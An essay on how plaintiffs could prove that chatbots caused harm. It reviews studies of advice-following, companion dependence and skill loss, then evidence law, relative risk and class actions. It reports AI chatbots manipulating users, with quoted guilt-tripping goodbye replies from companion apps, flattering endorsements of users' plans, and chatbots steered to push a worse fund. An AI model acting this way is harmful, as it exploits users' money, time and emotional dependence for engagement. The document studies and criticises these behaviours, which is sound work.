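Ana's case depends on whether people do what chatbots suggest. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) gave 2,302 people in the UK a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. So did 59.5% of the control group, perhaps because advice about a hobby is pleasant to follow.

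Luettgau and colleagues found that people followed a chatbot's high-stakes advice in more than 60% of cases. That helps Ana, because a company could hardly call it unforeseeable that she acted on its chatbot's advice. However, participants reported their own behaviour, and nobody checked whether they had followed the advice. The conversations briefly lowered well-being compared with chatting about hobbies, but the researchers found no lasting difference.

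Of these studies, *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) comes closest to measuring a financial loss. Participants set up a savings plan and chose between two virtual funds that tracked the same index. One charged a lower commission on each purchase, and the other charged a lower management fee at the end. If a saver puts in *x* each period, pays a commission *b* each time and loses a share *a* of the final value to the management fee, the payout is proportional to (*x* − *b*)(1 − *a*), however the market performs.

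Suppose one fund charges a $2 commission and a 3% fee, and another charges $4 and 2%. For someone who invests $100 each time, the low-commission fund is better, because 98 × 0.97 is about 95.1 and 96 × 0.98 is about 94.1. For someone who invests $500, the low-fee fund is better. Once a saver has chosen the amount, one of the funds will certainly pay less, so the researchers could identify a bad decision without knowing how the saver felt about risk, which they couldn't do with a business plan like Ana's.

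When the researchers told the chatbot to promote the worse fund, the share of people choosing the better one fell by 29.3 percentage points compared with people who got no advice. When they told it to promote the better fund, the share rose by 23.6 points. Human advisers who earned a commission also swayed people, but less. Telling people that the chatbot belonged to a bank with a financial interest in their choice made no clear difference.

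The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot can cause a costly decision, although the funds were virtual. It is less useful for Ana than it looks, because the chatbot in the experiment steered people towards a product, whereas hers praised an idea she already had.

### Messages that delay a goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how companion apps reply when a user says goodbye, which is what Ben complains of. They said goodbye 200 times on each of six apps and classified the replies. On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative, with rates ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, gave no manipulative replies, so companion apps evidently don't have to use them.

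GPT-4o wrote the users' side of the conversations, although the abstract refers to "1,200 real farewells". Each goodbye came after only four exchanges, so the audit measured how the apps behave towards a new user and could not show what they send to someone like Ben, who has used his for months. In three sets of real conversations, only between 11.5% and 23.2% included a farewell, although more than half of the longest ones did.

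To test whether the messages keep people from leaving, the researchers had 1,161 people chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot replied neutrally or with one of five manipulative messages, and people could then leave or stay. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies, or a plain "Okay. That's all for now", and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

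| Type of reply | Example | Average time before leaving | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "Goodbye and take care." | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hint of something to come | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going." | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | "You're just going to leave?" | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 48 |
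| Neediness | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 seconds | 70 |

The experiment is strong evidence that the messages change users' behaviour by keeping them in the chat longer, but the effect is small in absolute terms. The needy message, which is closest to what Ben gets, kept people for an extra 26 seconds. At that rate, he would have to say goodbye about 35 times a day to lose 15 minutes. If each user's time has a net value of $2.25 an hour, a million users who each said goodbye once a day would together lose about $6 million a year, compared with about $205 million if each lost 15 minutes a day.

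The effect might be larger for people who have become attached to a companion over months, but no experiment has tested this. De Freitas and colleagues compared five-minute and 15-minute conversations in which the chatbot hinted at something to come, and found no difference.

The researchers also asked why people stayed. Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, and anger explained some of the extra messages people sent in reply to the other tactics. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects. The result on enjoyment is useful to Ben, since the company's obvious defence is that he stays because he enjoys the conversation. The result on guilt is less helpful, because he says the messages work through guilt. About three-quarters of the people who kept talking after a manipulative message repeated that they wanted to go, and many were being polite.

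The backlash was in people's attitudes, and its strength did not match how well the messages kept them in the chat. The hint kept people longest but made them no more inclined to quit or sue than a neutral goodbye did. Experiments on dark patterns in websites similarly found that mild designs worked without annoying anyone. A regulator that waited for complaints would probably hear about the needy companions and miss the more effective ones.

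### Attachment and dependence

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough trial of dependence, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They made five versions of the chatbot by adjusting the model's internal activity, with replies that ranged from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship.

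Over the month, people came to find the warm versions less engaging. Even so, they reported more sadness when conversations ended than people with the cold versions did, and more desire for AI companionship in future, each by about six points on a 100-point scale. Psychologists describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern that also occurs in addiction. About 23% of all participants showed it. Roughly one more person showed it for every 23 who had a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the conversations were also about personal matters.

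The trial found no damage to health, and the pattern isn't a diagnosis. Kirk and colleagues ran one of the few trials to look for symptoms, using standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness and well-being. On a combined score for emotional health, the difference between warm and cold chatbots was zero, with a margin of error of about 0.05 standard deviations either way, and even a difference of 0.05 would be hard to notice in anyone's life.

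People who discussed personal problems with the chatbot ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, but they were no worse off than a separate group who had talked to it only once. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the group that talked to it once, so this second comparison only tentatively suggests that those who discussed personal problems missed out on a benefit rather than being harmed.

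The four-week MIT and OpenAI trial by Fang and colleagues, which Florida cites, also measured a symptom. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice versions of ChatGPT and to different kinds of conversation. Discussing personal topics made people slightly lonelier than open-ended conversation did, but also tended to make them less dependent. Florida relies on the trial's link between heavy use and loneliness, but the researchers didn't randomly assign how much people used the chatbot, so the link doesn't establish that heavy use made them lonelier. The trial also can't show whether people would have been better off without a chatbot, because everyone in it had one.

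*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot creates more attachment when it remembers its user, in a five-day study of 992 people who wanted relationship advice. Changes in how close people felt to the chatbot, and in how useful they found it, came mainly from repeated use rather than personalisation. Kirk and colleagues also found that memory made little difference to most of their outcomes. Both results count against the idea that a companion chatbot needs a user's private information to create attachment, and so against the privacy version of Ben's claim. However, Luettgau and colleagues found that people followed advice slightly more often when the chatbot had their personal details (77.7% compared with 73.6%).

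### How common dependence is

Trials can show what a chatbot causes, but not how many people are already dependent on one. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, or about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users at the time. The estimate comes from the company's own classification of messages people wrote, and does not show whether any of these users were harmed.

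Anthropic's 2026 study of disempowerment used an automated system to check about 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot, Claude, for signs that Claude might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. It found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in roughly one conversation in 1,300 and a severe risk of distorted actions in roughly one in 6,000. Users tended to rate the risky conversations more highly than others. The researchers usually couldn't see what users did after the conversation, so they mostly measured the risk of harm rather than actual harm.

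Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, came closer to measuring harm by reading 114 complete chat histories donated by 110 adults who used Replika or Character.AI. They left out fictional role-play, and in 63.2% of the histories they found at least one behaviour they associate with emotional overreliance.

The most widespread behaviour on the researchers' list was treating the companion as a real partner with experiences of its own, followed by sharing details of one's private life. Many contented users do both, which makes the figure less alarming than it sounds. The behaviours closest to dependence were rare. Five users wrote that they had no need to talk to other people, and one compulsively returned to the app. Just five chat histories contained 60.7% of all the messages the researchers marked.

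Nguyen and colleagues counted harm separately, and only if the conversation linked it to the companion. They found harm in 10.5% of the histories. Most of it was anger, sadness, distress or dependency, but one history included a divorce and another showed the companion displacing human relationships. These are among the very few losses recorded in research on chatbot users. The histories came from volunteers who donated their chats, and the study can only show that reliance and harm sometimes occur together. Half of the histories with usable dates covered a few hours or less, which is too short to see a friendship lapse.

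### Lost skills

Florida's evidence on critical thinking includes a study by Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT, who recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. The ChatGPT group showed weaker connections between brain regions, and most could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written. Only 18 people returned for the last session, in which the researchers switched who had help. Brain activity during a task is not a symptom or a loss, and people who let a machine write for them will naturally remember less of the text. Florida also cites a survey of office workers, which relied on the workers' own accounts of their thinking.

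In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey either GPT-4 or no AI while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students without AI, but scored 17% lower on a later exam taken without the chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely prevented the drop in exam scores.

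Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar effect in 52 software developers who were learning an unfamiliar programming tool. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who could not. Developers who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who let it write the code.

A lower exam mark is closer to a loss than anything in the brain recordings. But both trials measured skills that people failed to acquire, and a company would argue that failing to benefit someone does not harm them. Florida alleges cognitive decline, which means losing an ability a person already had. Proving that would require a trial that tested experienced people before and after months of chatbot use.

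### Evidence of benefit

The strongest evidence of benefit concerns loneliness, the symptom that critics of companion apps mention most. In earlier experiments, De Freitas and others found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. In one study, people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. The main reason for the benefit seemed to be that users felt heard. Some of the same researchers also produced the evidence that the apps manipulate users at the end of a conversation, which is compatible with the conversation itself being comforting.

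Carla may well be right that she is happier. But a companion that makes someone feel less lonely now might still leave her with fewer friends a year later, and a one-week study can't detect that. Kirk and colleagues found that warm chatbots improved people's mood right after a conversation by about 2.5 points out of 100 more than cold ones did. The improvement shrank over the month and did not show up in the health questionnaires at the end.

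### Why so few studies find a symptom or a loss

The main results of the trials and the chat histories are easier to compare side by side.

| Study | Attitude | Behaviour | Symptom | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Less willing to repair conflicts | Fewer apologies in letters | – | – |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Less satisfied with social life | No change in time with others | No difference in well-being | – |
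| Luettgau and colleagues | – | More people said they followed advice | No lasting difference in well-being | – |
| Greubel and colleagues | – | More people chose the worse fund | – | Lower payout from a virtual fund |
| De Freitas and colleagues | Some messages made people want to quit | Stayed 26 to 82 seconds longer | – | – |
| Kirk and colleagues | More attachment | No clear difference in choosing to say goodbye | No effect of warmth | – |
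| Akbulut and colleagues | Changed mainly with repeated use | Some differences in sharing information | – | – |
| Fang and colleagues | More dependence among heavy users | Less socialising among heavy users | More loneliness among heavy users | – |
| Nguyen and colleagues | – | Signs of overreliance in 63.2% of chats | Distress in a few chats | One divorce |
| Bastani and colleagues | – | More practice problems solved | – | Lower exam marks |

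Researchers have a duty to protect their participants, so they tend to remove the behaviour that the lawsuits are about. Luettgau and colleagues used a filter, which blocked harmful replies to 22 participants. After a pilot in which the chatbot sometimes escalated the emotional content of a conversation, Akbulut and colleagues rewrote its instructions to prevent this. These precautions were right, but they mean that the trials tested safer products than the ones people use at home. The gaps in the last two columns therefore do not mean that symptoms and losses are rare.

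*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) adds that people behave differently when they know researchers are recording them, and that long studies lose participants. In the three-week flattery trial, 15.7% of the people with a chatbot did not finish all their conversations.

The trials also involved very little chatbot use. Participants in the four-week British trial had 21 conversations of five to ten minutes each, or three and a half hours at most. Carla spends that long with her chatbot in two evenings, and Allan Brooks alleges that he spent more than 300 hours with his in three weeks. The null results on depression and loneliness are therefore reassuring about light users, but they are little evidence about people who use chatbots as much as Carla or Brooks.

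Severe harm may also be too rare for a trial to detect. If none of 2,000 participants had a breakdown, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 670. Among the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025, that rate would mean about 750,000 breakdowns.

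## Proving that a chatbot harmed a particular person or a population

A plaintiff must prove both general causation, meaning that a product can cause a given kind of harm, and specific causation, meaning that it caused this person's harm. Even if researchers proved that chatbots can cause psychotic breakdowns, Jacob Irwin, the Wisconsin man who is suing OpenAI over his breakdown, would still have to prove that ChatGPT caused it. Epidemiology, the study of disease in groups of people, deals only with general causation, as Green, Freedman and Gordis explain in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (2011). Courts decide cases about individuals, so someone has to use evidence about groups to judge what caused one person's harm. Sanders, Faigman and colleagues examine this problem in *Differential Etiology*.

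### Which experts a jury may hear

Jurors usually learn about research from expert witnesses, and a judge can stop an expert from testifying. In federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs that decision. According to the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for judges, the side that calls an expert must show that the witness is qualified and will help the jury. It must also show that the opinion is based on enough facts and applies reliable methods reliably to the case. Each of these points must be more likely true than not. Under a 2023 amendment, judges should also check that experts don't claim more than their methods support.

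The modern approach to scientific evidence comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), in which families blamed an anti-nausea drug, Bendectin, for birth defects. Until then, many courts had asked only whether scientists generally accepted a method. The Supreme Court told judges to assess a method's reliability themselves by considering whether anyone has tested it, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong answers, what standards control its use, and how widely scientists accept it. Chief Justice Rehnquist complained that this would turn judges into "amateur scientists". The families still lost, partly because their experts had done the research only for the lawsuit.

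The published trials of chatbots would do fairly well on this test, because their researchers were not working for either side in a lawsuit. Plaintiffs would have more trouble showing that the trials match what they allege. *A Recipe for Exclusion* (Winston & Strawn, 2026) describes a March 2026 ruling in which a federal court in California excluded experts who linked heavy metals in baby food to autism and attention disorders. The experts had relied on studies of lead and arsenic from any source, and the judge was not satisfied that those studies supported conclusions about baby food. An expert who reasons from a trial of GPT-4o to a companion app, or from loneliness scores to psychosis, can expect the same objection.

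California's state courts, where Irwin and Allan Brooks are suing, are more lenient. Judges there exclude only expert opinions that are "clearly invalid and unreliable". Judge Carolyn Kuhl discussed two examples in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2025). In one, a son blamed diesel exhaust at a railway for his father's lymphoma. An appeals court let his experts testify although no study had reached the same conclusion, reasoning that the first victims of a new hazard shouldn't lose because the research is unfinished. In the other, the courts excluded the opinion of an expert who blamed a diabetes drug for heart failure based on a single clinical trial. He admitted that the trial's result could have been chance, and he ignored human studies that found no link.

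### From a group's risk to one person's

Relative risk, or RR, is the rate of a harm among people who used a product divided by the rate among people who didn't. Lawyers sometimes turn it into the probability that the product caused one user's harm:

probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

Suppose 10 of every 1,000 people who don't use companion apps become depressed in a given year, compared with 13 of every 1,000 heavy users. The relative risk is 1.3, and three of the 13 cases are extra. The formula gives 0.3 / 1.3, or about 23%. If instead 25 of every 1,000 heavy users become depressed, the relative risk is 2.5 and 15 of the 25 cases are extra, so the formula gives 1.5 / 2.5, or 60%.

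The probability that an exposure caused a person's disease passes 50% when the relative risk passes 2. An epidemiology text on the website of PBS, the American public broadcaster, therefore takes a relative risk above 2 to mean that the exposure "more likely than not" caused the disease. The UK Supreme Court discussed this test in *Sienkiewicz v Greif* without having to rule on it. *Law and Epidemiological Evidence* (Laleng and Feeny, 2021) reports that the judges disagreed about the test and that it has stayed in use.

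The formula depends on several assumptions:

- The product caused the whole difference between the groups.
- The plaintiff resembles the people in the study, including in how much she used the product.
- The product adds new cases and doesn't just bring forward cases that were coming anyway.
- The product protects nobody.

The last assumption is doubtful for companion apps, which seem to relieve loneliness in some users. If an app prevented depression in five of the ten people who would have become depressed without it, but caused it in eight others, the total would again be 13. The relative risk would still be 1.3 and the formula would still give 23%, but the app would have caused eight of the 13 cases, or 62%.

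Yearly counts can also hide harm. If an app makes ten people depressed in March who would otherwise have become depressed in October, the yearly count doesn't change, but each of them loses seven months of good health. The federal reference manual and the *Restatement* both give earlier onset as a reason to distrust the shortcut. Schachtman Law's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) replies that researchers can calculate relative risk for shorter periods. They can, but only if somebody collected the data month by month.

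Even when the assumptions hold, a relative risk of 1.3 means that none of the 13 depressed users can recover damages on the statistics alone, although the company harmed three of them. At a relative risk of 2.5, all 25 can recover damages, including ten people the company didn't harm. Evidence about each person can make the results more accurate. A user with no history of depression may have a stronger case than average, and one who lost her job the same week she became depressed may have a weaker one.

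The formula works only for outcomes that either happen or don't, such as decisions, so it can't be applied to the small shifts in loneliness or well-being scores that most chatbot trials report. In the dark-patterns experiment, the aggressive design raised acceptance from 11.3% to 41.9%. The relative risk is 3.7, which puts the chance that the design caused any one acceptance at about 73%. Every person who accepted could therefore meet the civil standard, although some would have accepted anyway. Ana would need a trial in which flattered users invested more than twice as often as users who got a frank opinion.

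### Rival explanations and how to test them

A company will usually offer another explanation for the harm. Someone in the early stages of psychosis may send a chatbot a thousand messages because he is becoming ill. Lonely people may choose companion apps, which would make the apps appear to cause loneliness. And some harm would have happened anyway, as English judges decided about Graham Calvert's gambling losses.

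Companies have used such arguments throughout the social media litigation. In April 2026 Kuhl let jurors hear about alternative causes such as sexual assault (Daily Journal's *Alternative cause evidence allowed in social media addiction trial* (2026)). In a separate federal case, the companies argued that the plaintiff had admitted under questioning that their platforms' features did not harm him (Clough's *Deposition Sinks Social Media Bellwether Case, Judge Told* (2026)).

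A second cause doesn't necessarily defeat a claim. Kuhl gave the example of a wrongly dismissed employee who becomes depressed while also going through a divorce. The jury has to decide how much of the depression came from the dismissal. Causes can also work together. If a companion app makes only lonely people dependent, their loneliness is part of how the app harms them, not a separate explanation for the harm.

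Some research designs deal with these explanations much better than others.

| Design | How it would work for a chatbot | What it helps to rule out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Researchers assign people by chance to a flattering or a frank version | Earlier illness and self-selection; the control group shows how much harm comes anyway | Short, and milder than real use |
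| Company A/B test | The company does the same with its ordinary users | The same, on a much larger scale | Companies tend to measure use, not health |
| Before-and-after comparison | Researchers follow the same users through a change of model | Lasting differences between users | Something else may have changed that week |
| Withdrawal study | Heavy users stop or cut back, by random assignment | The idea that the harm has nothing to do with continued use | The most dependent users may refuse or drop out |
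| Dose-response study | Researchers compare light and heavy use | Chance, and also self-selection if researchers set the amount | People may use a chatbot more because they are ill |

OpenAI could compare the same users' plans and purchases before it released the flattering GPT-4o update, while the update was running and after the company withdrew it. Data from users of a rival chatbot over the same days would show whether anything else had changed. The update lasted less than a week, however, so the comparison could capture quick decisions, such as signing a lease, but not slower harms, such as losing a circle of friends.

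Withdrawal studies need careful reading too, because someone who feels miserable after a week without her chatbot may be dependent on it or may just miss something she liked. Checking whether she starts seeing her friends again after several months without it would be more informative.

Kara Bagot, a psychiatrist who testified for the social media plaintiffs, defended weaker kinds of study by arguing that researchers can't hide from people whether they are using social media. That defence is less persuasive for chatbots, because researchers can hide which version of a chatbot someone is using, as the four-week British trial did when it varied its chatbot's warmth. Judges could reasonably expect better evidence on chatbots, at least for effects mild enough to test ethically.

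### The social media rulings

Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm* (2025) reports that in September 2025 Kuhl let ten of eleven experts testify that social media can harm young people. The companies had objected that many of the studies were cross-sectional, meaning they surveyed people at a single moment and couldn't show whether the distress or the heavy use came first. Kuhl accepted that individual studies had limits but held that an expert may judge the research as a whole. One expert had done so with the Bradford Hill criteria, nine considerations that include how strong a link is, whether the supposed cause came first, and whether more exposure brings more harm.

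Kuhl also let experts describe "social media addiction" even though it is not a recognised diagnosis. Carla's lawyers could rely on that ruling for chatbot dependence. The companies cited a National Academies report, which found that the research did not show social media changing adolescents' health across the population. Kuhl answered that experts may disagree with such a report. Her ruling let jurors hear the theory without deciding whether it was correct.

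The social media companies objected that an expert had lumped all mental harms and all platforms together, an objection that could be stronger in a chatbot case. A federal judge had excluded experts on the painkiller acetaminophen partly for mixing autism and attention disorders with other conditions. Kuhl distinguished that case because the social media plaintiffs alleged a wide range of harms and the companies hadn't shown that their platforms differed in ways that mattered. Chatbot makers could probably offer better evidence of such differences, since the companion apps in the goodbye study varied widely in how often their replies were manipulative.

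Some plaintiffs may not need an expert on every point. At an October 2025 hearing described in Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* (2025), a defence lawyer argued that only an expert can identify the medical cause of a physical injury. Judge Kuhl asked where to draw the line between people who see a doctor about their distress and people who don't. California juries can already award damages for emotional distress without expert testimony. Bloomberg Tax's *Social Media Judge Eyes Users' Authority to Testify on Distress* mentions a stricter federal example, in which a court excluded the experts on the cholesterol drug Lipitor and said patients could not testify that it had caused their diabetes. A chatbot user could probably describe her own distress to a California jury without an expert, but she would likely need one to prove that the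 chatbot made her ill.

The federal social media cases had a similar result. In February 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to end a suit by the Breathitt County school district in Kentucky. Her *Order Denying Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) held that jurors could infer causation from circumstantial evidence. The district had evidence that features of each platform encourage compulsive use, that its students used the platforms, and that staff spent their days dealing with the results. Under Kentucky law, the features only had to be a substantial factor in causing the harm.

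Days later the judge refused to block six experts on disruption and costs in schools (Eslinger (2026), in *Social Media Cos. Can't Nix Experts In Schools' Health Trial*). In March she excluded three opinions by two of the social media companies' experts. According to Daily Journal's *Defense experts barred in federal social media addiction trial* (2026), the companies could not have experts testify at that trial that social media isn't harmful for children.

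Hollingsworth LLP's *The Social Media MDL Shows Why Rule 702 Must Be Properly Enforced* (2026), which advises defence lawyers, argues that the federal court let the jury decide questions of reliability that the amended rule assigns to the judge. The criticism doesn't apply to Kuhl, who was following California law. It is stronger against the federal rulings, and the baby food decision from the same federal court shows how much can depend on the judge and the studies. A chatbot plaintiff who can choose where to sue would probably do better in a California state court.

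### Chat logs and internal documents

Ben's chat log would show how long he stayed after each goodbye. A log also shows the order of events. If a user writes about spreadsheets for three months and becomes delusional only after the chatbot endorses his theory of physics, it is less likely that an illness he had before using the chatbot explains the delusions.

A chat log can't show what the user would have done after a different reply. It also leaves out people outside the chat, such as Ana's brother-in-law and the friends Carla stopped ringing. People joke, exaggerate and write fiction in their chats, and a conversation left open for two hours may contain only ten minutes of talking. The company can also use the log in its defence. If a user mentions years of loneliness in the first week, that message is strong evidence that the loneliness began before they used the chatbot.

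Internal documents can show what a feature does to people in general. Kuhl let experts tell jurors that the companies' own research agreed with theirs, but not what the companies had intended or known. She let Arturo Béjar, a former safety manager at Meta, testify, partly from Meta's usage data, that notifications and endless feeds encourage excessive use, but not that they cause depression, because he isn't qualified to give that opinion. An engineer who had run A/B tests at a companion-app company could give the same kind of evidence about goodbye messages, and that might be enough for Ben's complaint about lost time.

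Plaintiffs should ask for the raw records, not just the company's summaries. In February 2026 a judge ordered Meta to redo its figures on how long people spend on its apps, after attorneys general argued that the company had skewed them downward (Law360's *In re*). Law360 also reports that the states revealed at a trial in August that Instagram's in-house lawyers had removed data from a presentation on teenagers' safety.

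### One plaintiff, a class and a regulator

A person suing alone must prove both general and specific causation, and can draw on her own history to do so. In a class action, the same evidence has to work for most members. The best example for plaintiffs is *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), in which workers at an Iowa pork plant claimed pay for time spent putting on protective gear. Tyson had kept no record of that time, so an expert filmed some of the workers and calculated averages of about 18 or 21 minutes a day, depending on the department. The Supreme Court let the class rely on the averages because each worker could have used them in an individual suit.

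A single A/B test could likewise show how long the app's goodbyes delay people on average, but that average would include users who left at once and lost nothing. Under *TransUnion*, federal courts can't award damages to uninjured people, but it is less clear whether a class may include them at the start. The Supreme Court took up that question in *Labcorp v. Davis* but dismissed the case in 2025 without answering it. The company could use the app's logs to separate out the users who left immediately. Cases like Ana's and Carla's are much less suitable for a class, since each user has different plans, advisers and friends.

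A regulator needs to show only a probable injury across a population, so it doesn't have to prove specific causation, meaning that the chatbot harmed a particular person. It still has to look beyond the average. If 1% of users lose two hours a day and everyone else loses nothing, the average loss is 1.2 minutes a day, which sounds harmless. But in an app with a million users, 10,000 people would be losing two hours a day.

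Penalties are difficult to set even when nobody has to add up individual losses. Before their trial against Meta, the states proposed penalties of $1.4 trillion and Meta proposed $4 million. According to Law360's *In re*, the judge called the states' figure "unreasonable" and said Meta's was "not even a slap on the hand".

Lost time at work is easier to price. Breathitt's experts valued the staff time that social media had taken up at between $2.2 million and $3.0 million, far more than the $62,330 the district had spent on things like phone storage and monitoring software. They relied partly on a survey that asked teachers how many minutes a day they had lost since 2014, which few people can remember accurately. The companies argued that Kentucky law doesn't allow damages for lost time at all, but the judge let the case continue. She noted that uncertainty about the amount doesn't prevent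 recovery when it is reasonably certain that some damage occurred. Ben can use that principle too, but the evenings he lost were unpaid, so he has no salary to value them by.

### Evidence that would be enough for Ana, Ben and Carla

No court has decided how much evidence would be enough in cases like these. The thresholds in the table are judgements based on the civil standard of proof and what researchers could realistically measure.

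| | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would use the evidence | Ana herself | A regulator or a class | Carla herself |
| Comparison condition | A version that assesses the same plan frankly | The same app with a plain "good night" | A version that lets conversations end and encourages users to see friends |
| Outcome | Money invested and then lost | Extra minutes a day across all sessions | Failed attempts to cut down, and loss of regular contact with friends |
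| Size of effect | Flattered users invest more than twice as often | At least one extra minute a day on average | Heavy users lose contact more than twice as often |
| Duration | Until the business has clearly failed | Three months | One year |
| Value of the loss | The $20,000, less anything she gets back | What users would accept in return for the lost time | The cost of help in cutting down, plus a sum for lost companionship |

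Repeated tests of Ana's chatbot could prove that it flatters users, but not what she would have done after a franker answer. Her lawyers would need a randomised trial to show that. No ethics board would let researchers use flattery to make people lose their savings, so participants would have to risk small sums that the researchers had given them.

A relative risk below 2 could still be enough if Ana had strong personal evidence, such as a message in which she promised to drop the plan if the chatbot found a serious flaw. The flaw that a frank reply would have pointed out must also be the one that ruined the business, so the praise is not to blame if a flood closed her shop. If she sold her equipment for $3,000, her loss is $17,000.

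Ben's evidence would be the easiest to produce, because the company could set up the test in an afternoon and run it for three months, long enough to show whether people learn to ignore the messages. The test should count all of a user's time on the app, since someone who stays late tonight may open it less tomorrow. The net value of $2.25 an hour for Ben's time was only an assumption. To get a better figure, the company could offer randomly chosen users different small payments to keep the messages switched on. The amounts they refused would show how much they dislike the messages.

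Carla needs to prove that she is dependent and that the company caused it. Repeated failed attempts to cut down would show dependence. To prove causation, she would need a long study comparing users of her chatbot with users of a better-designed one. Both groups would have to include heavy users, and friends or phone records would have to confirm which users had stopped seeing their friends. The study should last about a year because friendships lapse slowly and the definitions of gambling and gaming disorder use the same period. Carla's own friendships must also have lapsed after her heavy use began.

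The amount of damages would remain the most arbitrary part of her case. Twelve counselling sessions at $150 each would cost $1,800, which a court could award without much trouble. The friendships have no market price, so a jury would have to choose a figure, as juries already do for pain, or a legislature would have to set one in advance.
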